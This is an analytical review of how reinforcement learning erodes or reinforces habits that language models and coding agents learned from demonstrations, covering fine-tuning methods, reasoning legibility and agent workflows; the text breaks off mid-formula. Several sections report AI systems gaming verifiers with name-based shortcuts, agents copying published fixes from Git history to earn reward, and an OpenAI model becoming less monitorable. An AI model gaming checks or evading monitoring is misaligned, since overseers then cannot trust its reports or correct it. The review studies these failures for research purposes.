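The o3-mini explanations helped even though the student model probably could not have written them. But demonstrations from a stronger model can also contain steps that the student never learns to complete. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* that such steps can make fine-tuning a poor preparation for reinforcement learning.

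Suppose a strong teacher responds to a bug report by starting a script that reproduces the failure, and usually follows this with a long debugger session. The student might learn from fine-tuning to start the script, but it would rarely continue as the teacher does and could not carry the plan through. Once it practises on its own attempts, it often reaches a point that the demonstrations covered thoroughly and then moves into situations they did not cover.

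Zhang and colleagues first compared several fine-tuning methods on logic puzzles, applying the same reinforcement learning after each. The methods often ranked differently after reinforcement learning than before it. For one model with 1.7 billion parameters, training only on demonstrated tokens to which the model already assigned high probability was the best method before reinforcement learning and the worst after it.

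Their own method, PEAR, keeps the usual fine-tuning loss but gives each demonstrated token a weight:

weight of token t = γ^(T − t) × product over all later tokens of (student's probability / teacher's probability)

T is the length of the demonstration, and γ, set to 0.999, slightly discounts tokens far from the end. A token counts for less if the student would be unlikely to continue from it as the teacher did. The researchers limit the factor that any single token contributes, with a minimum of about 0.92. Two surprising tokens therefore change little, but fifty in a row reduce the weight of the tokens before them to about 2%.

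Measured after identical reinforcement learning, PEAR raised average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks by 4 to 6 percentage points for three models and by 25 points, from 14% to 39%, for a fourth that had already learned from a different family of models. Weighting each token only by its own probability ratio did worse than ordinary fine-tuning for three of the four models in that comparison, so the benefit seems to depend on whether the student can follow the whole continuation.

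Ordinary demonstrations were still much better than none. In one test on logic puzzles, a 4-billion-parameter model reached 8% with reinforcement learning alone, about 50% after ordinary fine-tuning and about 60% after PEAR.

Models prepared with PEAR also changed less during reinforcement learning, as measured by the singular values of their weight matrices. The study measured accuracy and parameters, not whether the model keeps particular steps, so this only suggests that demonstrated plans might survive better. PEAR may work against some plans, because it gives less weight to tokens that lead to text the model would be unlikely to produce itself. For example, if a developer wants an agent to stop and ask before changing a test, and the agent would rarely do so by itself, PEAR could weaken that lesson while improving the agent's final success rate.

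### How long the runs were

Most of these results come from small models and short runs. The table gives the number of updates. For Yu and colleagues and for the chess study by Dionisopoulos and colleagues, this number is calculated from the number of problems and the batch size, assuming that training used each problem once.

| Experiment | Parameters | Reinforcement learning updates |
|---|---|---|
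| Yu and colleagues, main model | 3 billion | about 156 |
| Gandhi and colleagues | 3 billion | 250 |
| Dionisopoulos and colleagues, main runs | 7 billion | about 256 |
| Shen and colleagues | 20–680 million | 1,000–5,000 |

In the rewriting task of Abdulsalam and colleagues, compressed steps overtook the demonstrated ones only after about 12,500 updates. Update counts are not directly comparable across such different models and tasks, but a run of 250 updates can easily end before a slow replacement becomes visible. Other changes are quick. The small model in *Echo Chamber* dropped two of its three formats within one pass over the problems. A short run can therefore show that a model has lost a demonstrated habit, but a habit that remains after 250 updates could still disappear later.

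## Reasoning models followed through long reinforcement learning

Developers train reasoning models for many more updates than the few hundred in most experiments that vary demonstrations. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without demonstrations for 10,400 updates, about 40 times as many as the Countdown models received. Records of such training can reveal slow changes, although several conditions usually change at once. Some records concern a model's plan, and others concern its wording or the validity of its steps. Each of these can change while the other two stay the same.

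### Planning phrases

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, followed eight models through reinforcement learning, mostly on mathematics. They divided the models' output into planning tokens, which steer a solution ("Let's try a different approach"), and execution tokens, which carry it out ("so we add 5 to both sides").

A program identified planning phrases by how many solutions they appear in. It collected phrases of three to five words from a large set of successful solutions and grouped those with similar meanings. It then counted how many solutions contained at least one phrase from each group and kept the top 20% of groups. A phrase such as "let's consider the case" appears in many solutions, while the details of a calculation usually appear in only one. Any token inside a kept phrase counts as planning, and all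 other tokens count as execution.

The researchers then measured the variety of the planning phrases:

semantic entropy = − sum over all planning phrases of f × log f

Here f is a phrase's share of all planning phrases. A model that uses four phrases equally often scores 1.39 with natural logarithms. If it uses one phrase 97% of the time and each of the other three 1% of the time, it scores 0.17.

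Early in training, the models typically began to predict execution tokens with much more confidence. Later, their planning phrases became more varied while their solutions grew longer and more accurate. Wang and colleagues conclude that models first become reliable at routine steps and then improve mainly by exploring strategies. They show these trends as curves, with few numerical values. When they had GPT-4o sort failed attempts by cause, they found that planning errors fell more than other errors. In one Qwen base model, the other errors did not fall at all, which is surprising if routine steps improve first. The researchers suggest that better calculation could not fix a solution with the wrong plan.

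Four of the eight models, all instruction-tuned or distilled from another model, had a brief first phase or none. One was a Llama model trained to imitate R1's solutions, and its planning phrases became more varied from the start. The Llama-3.1-8B base model never shifted to planning, and its performance stalled and then declined. This resembles the Countdown result, in which a Llama model improved much more after it had been trained to imitate useful habits.

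But phrase counts are a weak measure of plan structure. The list of planning phrases includes "so", "but", "now" and "since", which means the first word of "so we add 5 to both sides" would count as planning. Semantic entropy also doesn't measure the order or content of subgoals. If the bug-fixing agent switched from writing "I need to reproduce the failure" to "I need to edit the file", the planning phrase, "need to", would be the same. The agent could also raise its score by writing "let me verify" more often without verifying anything.

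Wang and colleagues removed a random 30% of the phrases and got almost the same curves, so the result doesn't depend on a few particular phrases. But random removal leaves roughly the same mixture of real planning phrases and words like "so". This check therefore can't show that the phrases identify planning.

A training experiment gives somewhat better evidence that the phrases matter. The researchers modified GRPO so that planning tokens get 1.2 times the usual advantage in successful attempts and 0.8 times the usual penalty in failed ones. An instruction-tuned Qwen model with 4 billion parameters reached 73.1% on a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 68.5% after ordinary GRPO and 63.4% before reinforcement learning. An instruction-tuned Llama model showed no consistent benefit. The modification also favours planning phrases whether or not they help, because the larger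 bonus outweighs the smaller penalty even when a phrase is equally common in successes and failures. Ordinary GRPO would not consistently encourage or discourage such a phrase.

DeepSeek also counted ten words that suggest reflection, including "wait", "but" and "check", which three people had chosen. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, R1-Zero used these words five to seven times as often by the end of training. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between updates 4,000 and 7,000, and surged after update 8,000. But R1-Zero's responses also grew much longer, so the counts could rise even if the model reflected no more often per page. At update 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the length limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and response length jumped. The late surge in "wait" may be due as much to the new limit as to a strategy the model gradually discovered.

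### Language mixing in DeepSeek-R1

R1-Zero sometimes switched between English and Chinese within one chain of reasoning. Its reward depended only on the answer and the format, so switching cost nothing unless it led to a mistake. For R1, which it released in January 2025, DeepSeek added both demonstrations of readable reasoning and a further reward:

language reward = words in the target language / all words

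A side experiment shows that the demonstrations alone were not enough to keep a model's language consistent. DeepSeek took a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned from the same initial demonstrations as R1, and trained it with and without the language reward. The reward kept the model's language consistent, while without it consistency fell steadily over some 5,000 updates. The reward made little difference to the model's mathematics score and slightly lowered its coding score.

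Reinforcement learning therefore eroded a habit of wording that the demonstrations had taught, and an explicit reward prevented this. But a model that begins a calculation in English and finishes it in Chinese may be following the same plan throughout.

Because GRPO rescales rewards within each group, even a small language reward can be effective. Suppose eight attempts all solve a problem, seven entirely in English and one with 5% of its words in Chinese. The language reward gives the mixed attempt the same negative advantage it would get if it were the only one that failed.

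The KL penalty could do little to preserve the style R1 learned from demonstrations. DeepSeek set the penalty's coefficient, β, to 0.001 in the first round of reinforcement learning and replaced the reference policy with the latest model every 400 updates, so the penalty soon stopped measuring how far R1 had moved from the model trained on demonstrations.

Keeping a model to one language can hurt performance more than it did for DeepSeek. *Think Natively* (2025) reports that in *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025), GRPO amplified a model's existing imbalance between languages within a few hundred updates. A language-consistency reward reduced this drift, but accuracy fell sharply.

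R1 is more readable than R1-Zero, but comparing the two does not show how much the demonstrations contributed, because R1 also had the language reward and several further stages of training. The demonstrations were also not independent of reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* points out that they included reasoning generated by R1-Zero, which human annotators had filtered and corrected.

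### Illegible reasoning

Some reasoning models go beyond mixing languages and write passages that hardly make sense. In a comparison of 14 models on 198 graduate-level science questions, R1, R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ and Qwen3-235B all sometimes did this, then returned to ordinary language for the answer. In one attempt at a chemistry question, R1 wrote that "the benz Sibelius would have lost the D from C2". Six Claude reasoning models stayed legible. DeepSeek-V3 shares a base model with R1 and R1-Zero but almost never wrote this way, so reinforcement learning is the likely cause in DeepSeek's models.

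Illegible text was more common on harder questions and late in long attempts. Two tests on QwQ examined whether this text helps the model answer correctly. In the first, QwQ had to answer using only its reasoning up to the first illegible passage, and the number of wrong answers rose by 36%. But this cut also removed any readable work that came later, and cutting an entirely readable attempt at the same point might increase errors just as much.

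In the second test, QwQ answered every question 100 times. If illegible reasoning were more powerful, the illegible attempts should have succeeded more often. But the correlation between legibility and correctness averaged only 0.061, and it was positive on some questions and negative on others. QwQ may make some use of illegible passages, but they show no sign of working better than ordinary language.

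Researchers have also tried to produce illegible reasoning deliberately. They took two small Qwen models that had learned to reason by imitating R1 and trained them with GRPO on mathematics problems, varying three conditions.

The first was the sampling temperature. Raising it makes unlikely tokens more common. At a temperature of 1.5, with a small bonus for unpredictable output, several runs produced a growing number of strange words while accuracy on school mathematics held steady or rose. Words such as "Schedulers" and "Illuminate" appeared in independent runs. The useful reasoning was still readable between them, and the models seemed to have learned to ignore the rest. At a temperature of 1.3, or without the bonus, the models produced little or no strange text on these problems. DeepSeek lowered the temperature to 0.7 in R1's second round of reinforcement learning because higher values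 led to incoherent text.

The second condition was the KL penalty, which the researchers reversed in some runs to reward the model for moving away from the reference policy. In those runs, the models often solved the problem in readable language and then added hundreds of meaningless characters. At a temperature of 0.3, they could stay readable despite the reversed penalty. A model can therefore move far from the reference policy without changing its useful reasoning. It can also change its plan while staying close to that policy.

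The third was a length budget that penalized responses for being too long or too short. After training on about 30,000 problems with a budget of 50 tokens, the 7-billion-parameter model wrote exactly 50 tokens and mostly stopped doing useful calculations. When the researchers lowered the budget gradually, responses shrank to about 180 tokens and accuracy fell from a peak of 80% to 47%, though the reasoning remained mostly readable. In the circuit task of Abdulsalam and colleagues, a tight limit led a model to combine demonstrated steps into valid larger ones. These mathematics runs show that pressure to be brief can also lead a model to stop doing most of the useful calculations.

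In these experiments, another language model, Grok 4 Fast, graded readability. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that researchers define legibility inconsistently and often rely on a strong model or human annotators to judge it. It adds that a trace can be coherent line by line and still omit a crucial step that only a strong model could fill in, so a high readability score does not mean that a demonstrated plan is still complete.

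### Later measurements at OpenAI

Monitorability is a more practical measure of reasoning text: how well a reader can detect behaviour such as cheating from what a model writes. It did not fall much on average during the training of two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-5.1. But on some tasks that the models could do without much written reasoning, the reasoning became shorter and monitorability dropped. These measurements were taken on the same model over time, so they are better evidence about training than a comparison between two released models.

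OpenAI found a larger change between two of its 2026 models. In its September safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model is less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra conceals reasoning inside ordinary, seemingly unrelated text. According to the model card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, monitorability fell "across most output token lengths", so shorter reasoning probably isn't the whole explanation.

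OpenAI cautions that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. They measure what Astra can do with its reasoning text more than what it usually does. The comparison is also weak evidence about reinforcement learning because the two models may differ in design. According to the news site Forkast, Astra uses recurrent depth, a technique that repeats internal processing without writing it out. If so, the architecture, rather than any reward, may have moved some of Astra's reasoning out of the text.

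### Testing a rule by changing the names

Readable reasoning can still lead to an answer that does not do the task. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, test for this with puzzles about trains. The model reads descriptions of several trains and their cars, with each train labeled eastbound or westbound, and must give a general rule for which trains go east.

Suppose train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. A suitable rule is "a train goes east if it has a red car". But the model could also answer "train0 goes east, train1 goes west", which labels every example correctly without giving a rule. A verifier that checks only the labels would accept both answers.

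To tell a rule from a list of named trains, Helff and colleagues rename all the trains and cars but leave colours and other attributes unchanged. If train0 becomes t1, a rule about red cars still works, but a list that includes train0 fails because there is no longer a train0. They count an answer as a shortcut if it passes the ordinary check but fails after the renaming. Some shortcuts looked like rules. In one puzzle, GPT-5 wrote that a train goes east if it has any of several cars, which it listed by name.

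The test needs only the final answer, so researchers can apply it to commercial models with hidden reasoning. It misses shortcuts that do not depend on names. For example, a model could list the complete description of every eastbound train, including colours and lengths. This list would still work after the renaming, even though it is no more of a general rule than the first one.

### Olmo-3 and Olmo-3.1

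Helff and colleagues gave many models 1,000 of these puzzles, 250 at each of four difficulty levels, with one attempt per puzzle. Two of them were open models with 32 billion parameters, Olmo-3 and Olmo-3.1. According to Helff and colleagues, Olmo-3.1 had the same training set-up as Olmo-3 but more outcome-based reinforcement learning. In the table, "solved" means the rule still worked after the renaming.

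| Difficulty | Olmo-3: solved | Olmo-3: shortcuts (of 250) | Olmo-3.1: solved | Olmo-3.1: shortcuts (of 250) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 99% | 0 | 81% | 2 |
| Easy | 68% | 0 | 60% | 1 |
| Medium | 11% | 0 | 11% | 3 |
| Hard | 2% | 0 | 2% | 7 |

Olmo-3.1 took 13 shortcuts and Olmo-3 took none. If the two models were equally prone to shortcuts, the chance of all 13 coming from the same model would be about 1 in 4,000. The total is small, but it matters on the hardest puzzles, where Olmo-3.1 found only about five real rules and took seven shortcuts. A verifier that checked only labels would have scored Olmo-3.1 at nearly 5% on these puzzles, more than twice Olmo-3's score, even though the two models found real rules about equally often.

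Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to the additional training. That is plausible, but the table also shows a drop from 99% to 81% on the basic puzzles, which has little to do with shortcuts. Either longer training made the model worse at easy puzzles or the two models differed in some other way, such as the mixture of training problems. Olmo-3.1 also wrote about 9% fewer tokens in total, so more reasoning doesn't explain its shortcuts. The comparison includes no checkpoints between the two models, so it can't show when the shortcuts appeared. It also leaves out the model as it was after demonstration fine-tuning, so it measures a change late in reinforcement learning and not the full drift from a demonstrated procedure.

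Results for other models show that such counts depend heavily on test conditions. GPT-5-mini took no shortcuts at its low reasoning setting, 32 at medium and more than 80 at high. Researchers who compared a model before and after training, but allowed more reasoning after, could therefore mistake the effect of the setting for an effect of training. The smaller GPT-5-nano took 368 shortcuts. An Olmo-3 model with 7 billion parameters took none despite its outcome-based training, and it also solved few of the puzzles.

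A separate experiment varied only the verifier. The researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model on the train puzzles for about 500 updates each. They rewarded one copy using the ordinary check and the other using the check with changed names. Throughout training, they scored both copies on both checks, with a maximum score of 10.

For the copy trained with the ordinary check, the two scores rose together until about update 250. After that, the ordinary score kept rising while the score with changed names levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points. The other copy never developed a noticeable gap. So in this set-up, the weaker check caused the shortcuts. The experiment used one small model and one kind of puzzle, and it did not vary the demonstrations.

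### Separating the causes

Comparing a model before and after long training can show how much its reasoning changed and, with enough checkpoints, when. A single clear loss, such as the decline in language consistency in DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model, refutes the claim that habits learned from demonstrations always survive.

Finding the cause is harder when the training problems, the length of training and the verifier all change together. Even within one run, a later checkpoint has been trained on more problems and for more updates, and the developer may have changed the settings partway through, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero's length limit. To separate these effects, researchers would need to start several runs from the same fine-tuned model and control what differs between them.

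Changing one condition at a time may still miss effects that depend on two conditions together. In the Olmo experiment with two verifiers, the shortcuts appeared only when the verifier was weak and the run was longer. There was almost no gap after 200 updates with the weaker verifier or after 500 with the stronger one. A researcher who started with a short run and the stronger verifier, then changed only the verifier or only the length, would conclude that neither mattered. Testing every combination of two verifiers, two run lengths and two sets of problems would take eight runs, or sixteen with two sets of demonstrations.

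## Working habits of coding agents before and after reinforcement learning

Coding agents issue commands, so a program can count how often they read a file, run the tests or reopen something they have just edited. In 2026, several research groups published such counts from before and after reinforcement learning. On most measures, the agents worked more carefully afterwards.

A count like this measures drift from demonstrations only if the agent first learned from demonstrations that contained the habit. Three of the four training studies discussed here started from a released model and added no demonstrations. The developers of those models may well have used demonstrations, but the three papers do not describe them. Only one study, on office work, counts the same habits before imitation, after imitation and after reinforcement learning.

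### Rereading, testing and reproducing

In *LEGO-RL*, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B to repair bugs in code repositories. The model went through 2,699 bugs three times, making eight attempts at each bug per pass, and earned a reward of 1 if its repair passed hidden tests. The researchers ran the training separately in three harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and instructions. They report detailed counts of the model's habits for one harness, OpenHands. In that harness, the share of bugs solved on the benchmark SWE-bench Verified rose from 64.0% to 70.4%.

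A program scanned the first 420 and last 420 attempts in that run. The first 420 are less than one batch of 512, so they come from the released model almost unchanged.

| Habit | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Rereads a file after editing it | 73.6% | 98.1% |
| Runs the test suite | 85.0% | 93.6% |
| Reproduces the failure before editing | 6.7% | 11.2% |
| Solves the bug despite a failed command | 63.9% | 66.8% |
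| Files examined before the first edit | 3.45 | 6.92 |

The agent rarely reproduced the failure, even at the start of this run. Either the model's developers had never demonstrated this step, so there was no imitated habit to lose, or they had demonstrated it and the habit had mostly disappeared before the run began.

Percentage points understate the growth of a rare habit, so odds, as in the replicator equation, give a fairer comparison. The odds of rereading an edited file rose by a factor of about 18, of running the test suite by 2.6, and of reproducing the failure by 1.8. On this scale, reproduction did not lag far behind testing. But the agent reproduced the failure in only 47 attempts, up from 28, and if the attempts came in full groups of eight, each sample covers only about 53 bugs. A few easily reproduced bugs could account for much of the difference.

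The agent also took many more turns, 83.1 per attempt instead of 46.6, which gave it more chances to inspect files. The number of files it examined before editing roughly doubled, growing only a little faster than the number of turns. Inspection made up about 34% of its tool calls both early and late, counting both shell commands and the harness's own viewing command.

After reinforcement learning, the agent solved bugs more reliably. The share it solved in all eight attempts rose from 28.3% to 39.4%, while the share it solved at least once rose only from 83.2% to 87.9%. This fits the view that reinforcement learning mostly changes how often a model uses abilities it already has.

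### How much a habit has to help

In *CodeMidas*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train MiMo-V2.5, a released model from Xiaomi, on 5,545 coding tasks. For each task, they removed a working feature from an open-source codebase and asked the agent to write it again, with a reward of 1 if the result passed hidden tests. The study had no demonstration stage, and the researchers did not examine whether the model's earlier training had included demonstrations of the habits they counted.

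Between early and late training, the number of distinct read and search requests the agent made before its first edit rose from 27.2 to 40.1. The agent also tested its work in more ways, with the number of distinct checks after the last edit rising from 2.03 to 2.53. It drafted more of its code in its reasoning before writing it to a file. The share of sampled fragments of new code that had already appeared in the reasoning rose from 36% to 63%.

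The researchers found similar changes on benchmarks outside the training set. On ProgramBench, where the agent builds a whole program, exploration before the first edit rose by 50% even though the average attempt shrank from 155 turns to 123, so longer attempts can't explain all of the extra exploration. The number of distinct checking commands after the last edit hardly changed there, going from 0.93 to 0.99.

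Ye and colleagues also compared attempts at the same task by the same version of the model to test whether the habits were associated with success. Attempts in which the agent wrote and ran its own checks succeeded 4.2 percentage points more often than the others (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 6.6).

An outcome reward can reinforce a habit with an advantage this small. Suppose half of the attempts at a task include such a check and 45% of all attempts succeed. The bracket in the push formula is then about 0.04, less than a tenth of its value for the shortcut in the earlier example. Chance typically moves the bracket by about 0.18 in one group of 32 attempts, the group size used here, but by less than 0.01 when averaged over a thousand groups, so the small advantage remains.

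Exploration grew by 47% during training, compared with 25% for distinct checks, yet attempts with more exploration than usual succeeded only 0.7 percentage points more often (interval −1.9 to 3.7). Exploration may have grown because it helps by an amount too small for this comparison to detect, or because it tends to accompany other habits that help. A habit that becomes more common during outcome-based training therefore does not necessarily make success more likely.

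### Fewer steps and broader tests

Careful work does not always take more steps. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open trillion-parameter model, on 1,700 expert-written tasks. They used no imitation stage or KL penalty, and they report nothing about demonstrations in the model's earlier training. The reward was the fraction of requested checks that passed, or zero if the agent broke any test of existing behaviour.

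After training, the median attempt fell from 150 steps to 98 on DeepSWE, a benchmark that involves adding features to existing repositories, and from 102 to 78 on Terminal-Bench 3, a set of command-line tasks. The model also solved more tasks on both. In these results and those of Du and Ye, attempts became shorter where they had taken more than 100 steps before training, and longer where they had taken fewer than 75. With so few cases, this may be a coincidence.

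A step count does not show whether or how the plan changed. The agent worked on both benchmarks by writing shell commands, and one command can search for a file, edit it and run a test. A drop from 150 steps to 98 could mean that the agent combined more actions into each command, stopped trying approaches that failed, or skipped some checks.

Mehta and colleagues read pairs of attempts from before and after training and concluded that the trained model tested more broadly. In one task, the agent had to support default values for the parameters of both named and unnamed functions. The original model handled only unnamed functions and wrote tests only for those. The trained model first tested the named-function example in the specification, then several other forms.

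All of these pairs came from tasks that the original model failed and the trained model solved, which favours the trained model. Even two runs of the same model solve somewhat different tasks. The original model scored 26.5% on DeepSWE in the researchers' run and 31.0% on the public leaderboard. In tasks that only the second of two such runs solved, the second run would often show better testing. To show that the habit became more common, the researchers would have had to count it in a random sample of attempts.

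The rule against breaking existing behaviour is closer to the restrictions a developer might demonstrate. In one task, the original model removed a website's layout problem partly by deleting two components it should have preserved, while the trained model kept them. But the reward enforced this rule directly, and the original model already mostly followed it, since 84% of its failed attempts on DeepSWE passed every test of existing behaviour. The study does not report a comparable figure for the trained model.

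### One agent at three stages

In *Agent-R²*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that produces reports, spreadsheets and other office documents. They first trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a released 4-billion-parameter model, to imitate about 3,000 demonstrations by Claude Opus 4.5. They then trained it with GRPO on about 1,000 other tasks. The reward came from another language model, which scored the finished document against a list of requirements and gave no credit for how the agent worked.

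The researchers evaluated all three versions on GDPval, a benchmark of 220 professional tasks.

| Measure | Released model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reopens the document after writing it | 0.5% | 91.7% | 95.8% |
| Writes the document despite an unfixed error | 55.0% | 16.0% | 11.0% |
| Fixes numerical errors | 60.7% | 79.6% | 85.7% |
| Leaves placeholder text in the document | 12.5% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
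| Tool-call steps per task | 6.7 | 39.0 | 33.1 |
| Tool-call errors per task | 2.9 | 16.3 | 12.9 |
| Tasks completed | 86.8% | 78.2% | 90.9% |

Imitation produced most of the change in rechecking, raising the rate from 0.5% to 91.7%, and reinforcement learning preserved it. The researchers didn't count how often Claude rechecked its documents, but such a large increase is hard to explain unless the demonstrations often included this step. The further rise to 95.8% after reinforcement learning may be due to chance. The rate covers only tasks in which the agent wrote a document, roughly 170 to 200 judging by the completion rates.

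The second row shows the percentage of errors during document building that the agent bypassed, not a percentage of the 220 tasks. The fine-tuned model made over five times as many errors as the released one. So if the same fraction of errors occurred during building at every training stage, the fine-tuned model bypassed more errors per task than the released model, despite its much lower bypass rate. Reinforcement learning reduced both the bypass rate and the number of errors, so the improvement at that stage is more certain.

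During reinforcement learning, successful computation steps fell from 11.9 to 7.3 per task, while steps for reading the attached files stayed at 3.4. Pan and colleagues conclude that the agent cut redundant computation. They note that longer attempts scored lower within each model, but harder tasks could cause both the extra length and the lower scores.

The training set-up may also have favoured shorter work. During reinforcement learning, the agent could take at most 40 turns and received no reward if it produced no document. The fine-tuned model averaged 39 steps on GDPval, where the limit was 100. If it took a similar number of steps on the training tasks, many of its attempts would have run out of turns, and a long calculation could have left it with no reward.

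The share of numbers in the documents that also appear in the instructions or attachments rose from 34.6% to 38.8%, which also fits this explanation. Pan and colleagues treat the increase as a sign of better grounding, but an agent that copied more figures and calculated fewer would also score higher, because a correctly calculated total need not appear in any source file. The agent kept the demonstrated habit of checking the document, but it may have done less calculation than was demonstrated.

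Other office agents might behave differently, because the study covers only one small model, and its reward came from a judge that could see placeholder text and missing figures in the document. The study also counts reopening a document as rechecking, even if the agent ignores what it finds. The improvement in error fixing suggests that the agent did respond to problems, but the researchers did not alter a reopened document to test whether the agent would notice.

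### Workflows that models bring with them

A developer can also put a plan in the agent's instructions. How closely the agent follows it depends partly on the workflow it would use anyway. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) examined 21,120 attempts by four models (GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small) to repair bugs. They used eight versions of the instructions. The standard plan had four phases: navigate the code, reproduce the bug, patch it and validate the patch. The other versions left out the plan, removed or added a phase, changed the order, or repeated the standard plan every five steps.

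They scored each attempt in three ways and combined the results:

compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

Coverage is the share of planned phases that appear in the agent's work. Order is the share of planned phases that first appear in the right sequence. Fidelity is the share of the agent's phases that were in the plan. An agent that navigates, patches and submits scores 0.5 for coverage, 0.5 for order and 1 for fidelity, or 0.63 overall. An agent that completes all four planned phases in order but also runs the repository's existing tests scores 0.93, because the plan did not include those tests. The score therefore penalises some good engineering. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small often ran existing tests without being told to.

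Without a plan, the models followed different workflows. Devstral-small mostly kept to the standard four phases. GPT-5 mini often left out reproduction, and the two DeepSeek models usually went straight from navigation to the patch. All four solved fewer bugs than with the standard plan. Liu and colleagues infer that the models learned these workflows in training.

That is a reasonable inference, but the study compares finished models, not stages of training, so it can't show whether a workflow came from demonstrations, reinforcement learning or ordinary text about programming. DeepSeek-R1 followed the standard plan less closely than DeepSeek-V3, but reinforcement learning is not the only difference between them. Under some instructions, most of R1's attempts also contained malformed tool calls, which can end an attempt before the later phases, so its low compliance is partly a failure to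 operate the tools.

Repeating the plan every five steps increased the success rates of all four models but clearly improved compliance only for DeepSeek-V3, so closer adherence to the phases can't fully explain the gains. The reminders may have helped the other models return to the repair after a digression, which might not raise their compliance scores.

A poor plan could be worse than no plan. When the instructions listed every phase except reproduction, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small reproduced bugs less consistently than they did without a plan, and their success rates fell notably. But when the instructions moved reproduction after the patch, Devstral-small still tended to reproduce the bug first. Adding a useful phase could also lower the success rate. DeepSeek-V3 solved fewer bugs when the plan included running the existing tests at the start, possibly because their long output distracted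 it from finding the fault.

The standard plan sometimes hindered repairs too. In repeated runs, each model consistently solved between 4 and 16 bugs only when it had no plan. Liu and colleagues read these attempts and found that, under the standard plan, the models had written faulty reproduction tests and then kept changing the patch to satisfy them. Without the plan, they skipped reproduction and wrote a correct patch, although they may have remembered some of these public repairs from training. An outcome reward would only weakly reinforce a step that often helps but sometimes misleads, which may be why reproduction increased so little in the agent that Du and colleagues trained.

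### Habits that do not help to pass the tests

Rereading an edit, running the tests and fixing errors all plausibly help an agent earn its reward, so the push formula predicts the growth in these habits. That growth is good evidence against the idea that outcome-based training generally makes agents careless. It is much weaker evidence about restrictions such as asking before changing a test, because none of the four training studies reports how often agents followed such a restriction before and after training.

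Du and colleagues came close to measuring what happens to a restriction when breaking it brings no benefit. Their system undid any changes to the test files before grading, so editing the tests could not affect the reward. They report how often agents edited tests before this defence was introduced, but not how often agents still tried afterwards. Comparing the rate of these attempts at the start and end of the training run would show what happened to the restriction.

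They did find that one unhelpful habit became more common. On a fixed set of 500 validation bugs, the share of attempts in which the agent used up its budget repeating itself without progress rose from 1.6% to 5.4%. The program inferred this category from repetition, so it is less reliable than a count of edited files. Even so, the increase means an agent can become more careful on average and also get stuck more often.

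One of the plan variations also adds a step that seems to have little effect on reward. When Liu and colleagues told the agents to summarise their changes before submitting, three of the four models solved about as many bugs as before. A summary helps the person reviewing the repair, but it comes too late to affect whether the repair passes. A developer could easily demonstrate this habit during fine-tuning and count how often it remains after reinforcement learning. None of the four training studies tracked such a habit.

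## Shortcuts and reward hacking in coding agents

The agents in those four studies reread more files and ran more tests after reinforcement learning. Several teams have also seen agents stop diagnosing bugs during training because the answer was available in their environment.

### Copying the published fix

Most realistic training tasks for bug-fixing agents come from the history of public projects. A developer chooses a bug that programmers have already fixed, sets the repository back to the version just before the fix, and uses the tests that failed before the fix and passed after it as hidden tests. This is easy because Git stores a project's successive versions. However, *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) explains that going back to an older version doesn't delete the later ones. Unless the developer removes them, the published fix stays on the agent's machine.

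An agent that finds the fix can copy it and receive a reward of 1. It may still read the report and run the tests, but it no longer has to reproduce the failure or find the cause. This shortcut is harder to detect than the repair that failed on empty lists, because the copied code is correct. Further tests would pass, and a programmer who read the repair would see nothing wrong. Only the trajectory shows where the code came from. The harm appears later, when the agent works on a bug that nobody has fixed yet.

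Comparing the agent's repair with the published one is also inconclusive. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), a model that wasn't shown the reference repairs still matched them in 28 of its 91 passing attempts. It may have remembered them from a public benchmark, or the reference repair may have been the shortest fix.

### Reports from training runs

The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, reports that the official environments for SWE-bench, a widely used set of real bugs, did not properly delete the published fixes. Xiaomi's researchers trained the open model Qwen3-32B in environments they had not cleaned, then searched its trajectories for keywords such as a command that lists the repository's complete history. They plot these attempts over the training run and conclude that the model tends to earn rewards by looking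 at later versions of the code. They give no rates in the accompanying text.

A keyword count is easy to compute but crude. Gui treats the same history-listing command as ordinary engineering, because programmers use it routinely and may come across later versions by accident. Some of the keywords could therefore come from general exploration, which grew by 47% when Ye and colleagues trained another Xiaomi model. The count also can't show whether the agent copied anything.

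Xiaomi's researchers then cleaned their environments and say they repeatedly confirmed that MiMo-V2-Flash did not hack its reward. However, *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), which describes a later model, mentions a tendency towards reward hacking in early experiments.

In *MACO-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on several kinds of task at once, including adding features to existing software. In one early run, the agent exploited exposed copies of the finished code in 12.33% of its attempts at these feature tasks, and in 42.84% of the attempts that earned a reward.

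These two figures are enough to estimate how strongly the reward favoured copying. If a share p of all attempts earned a reward, the bracket in the push formula is

0.4284 − (0.1233 − 0.4284p)/(1 − p) = 0.305/(1 − p)

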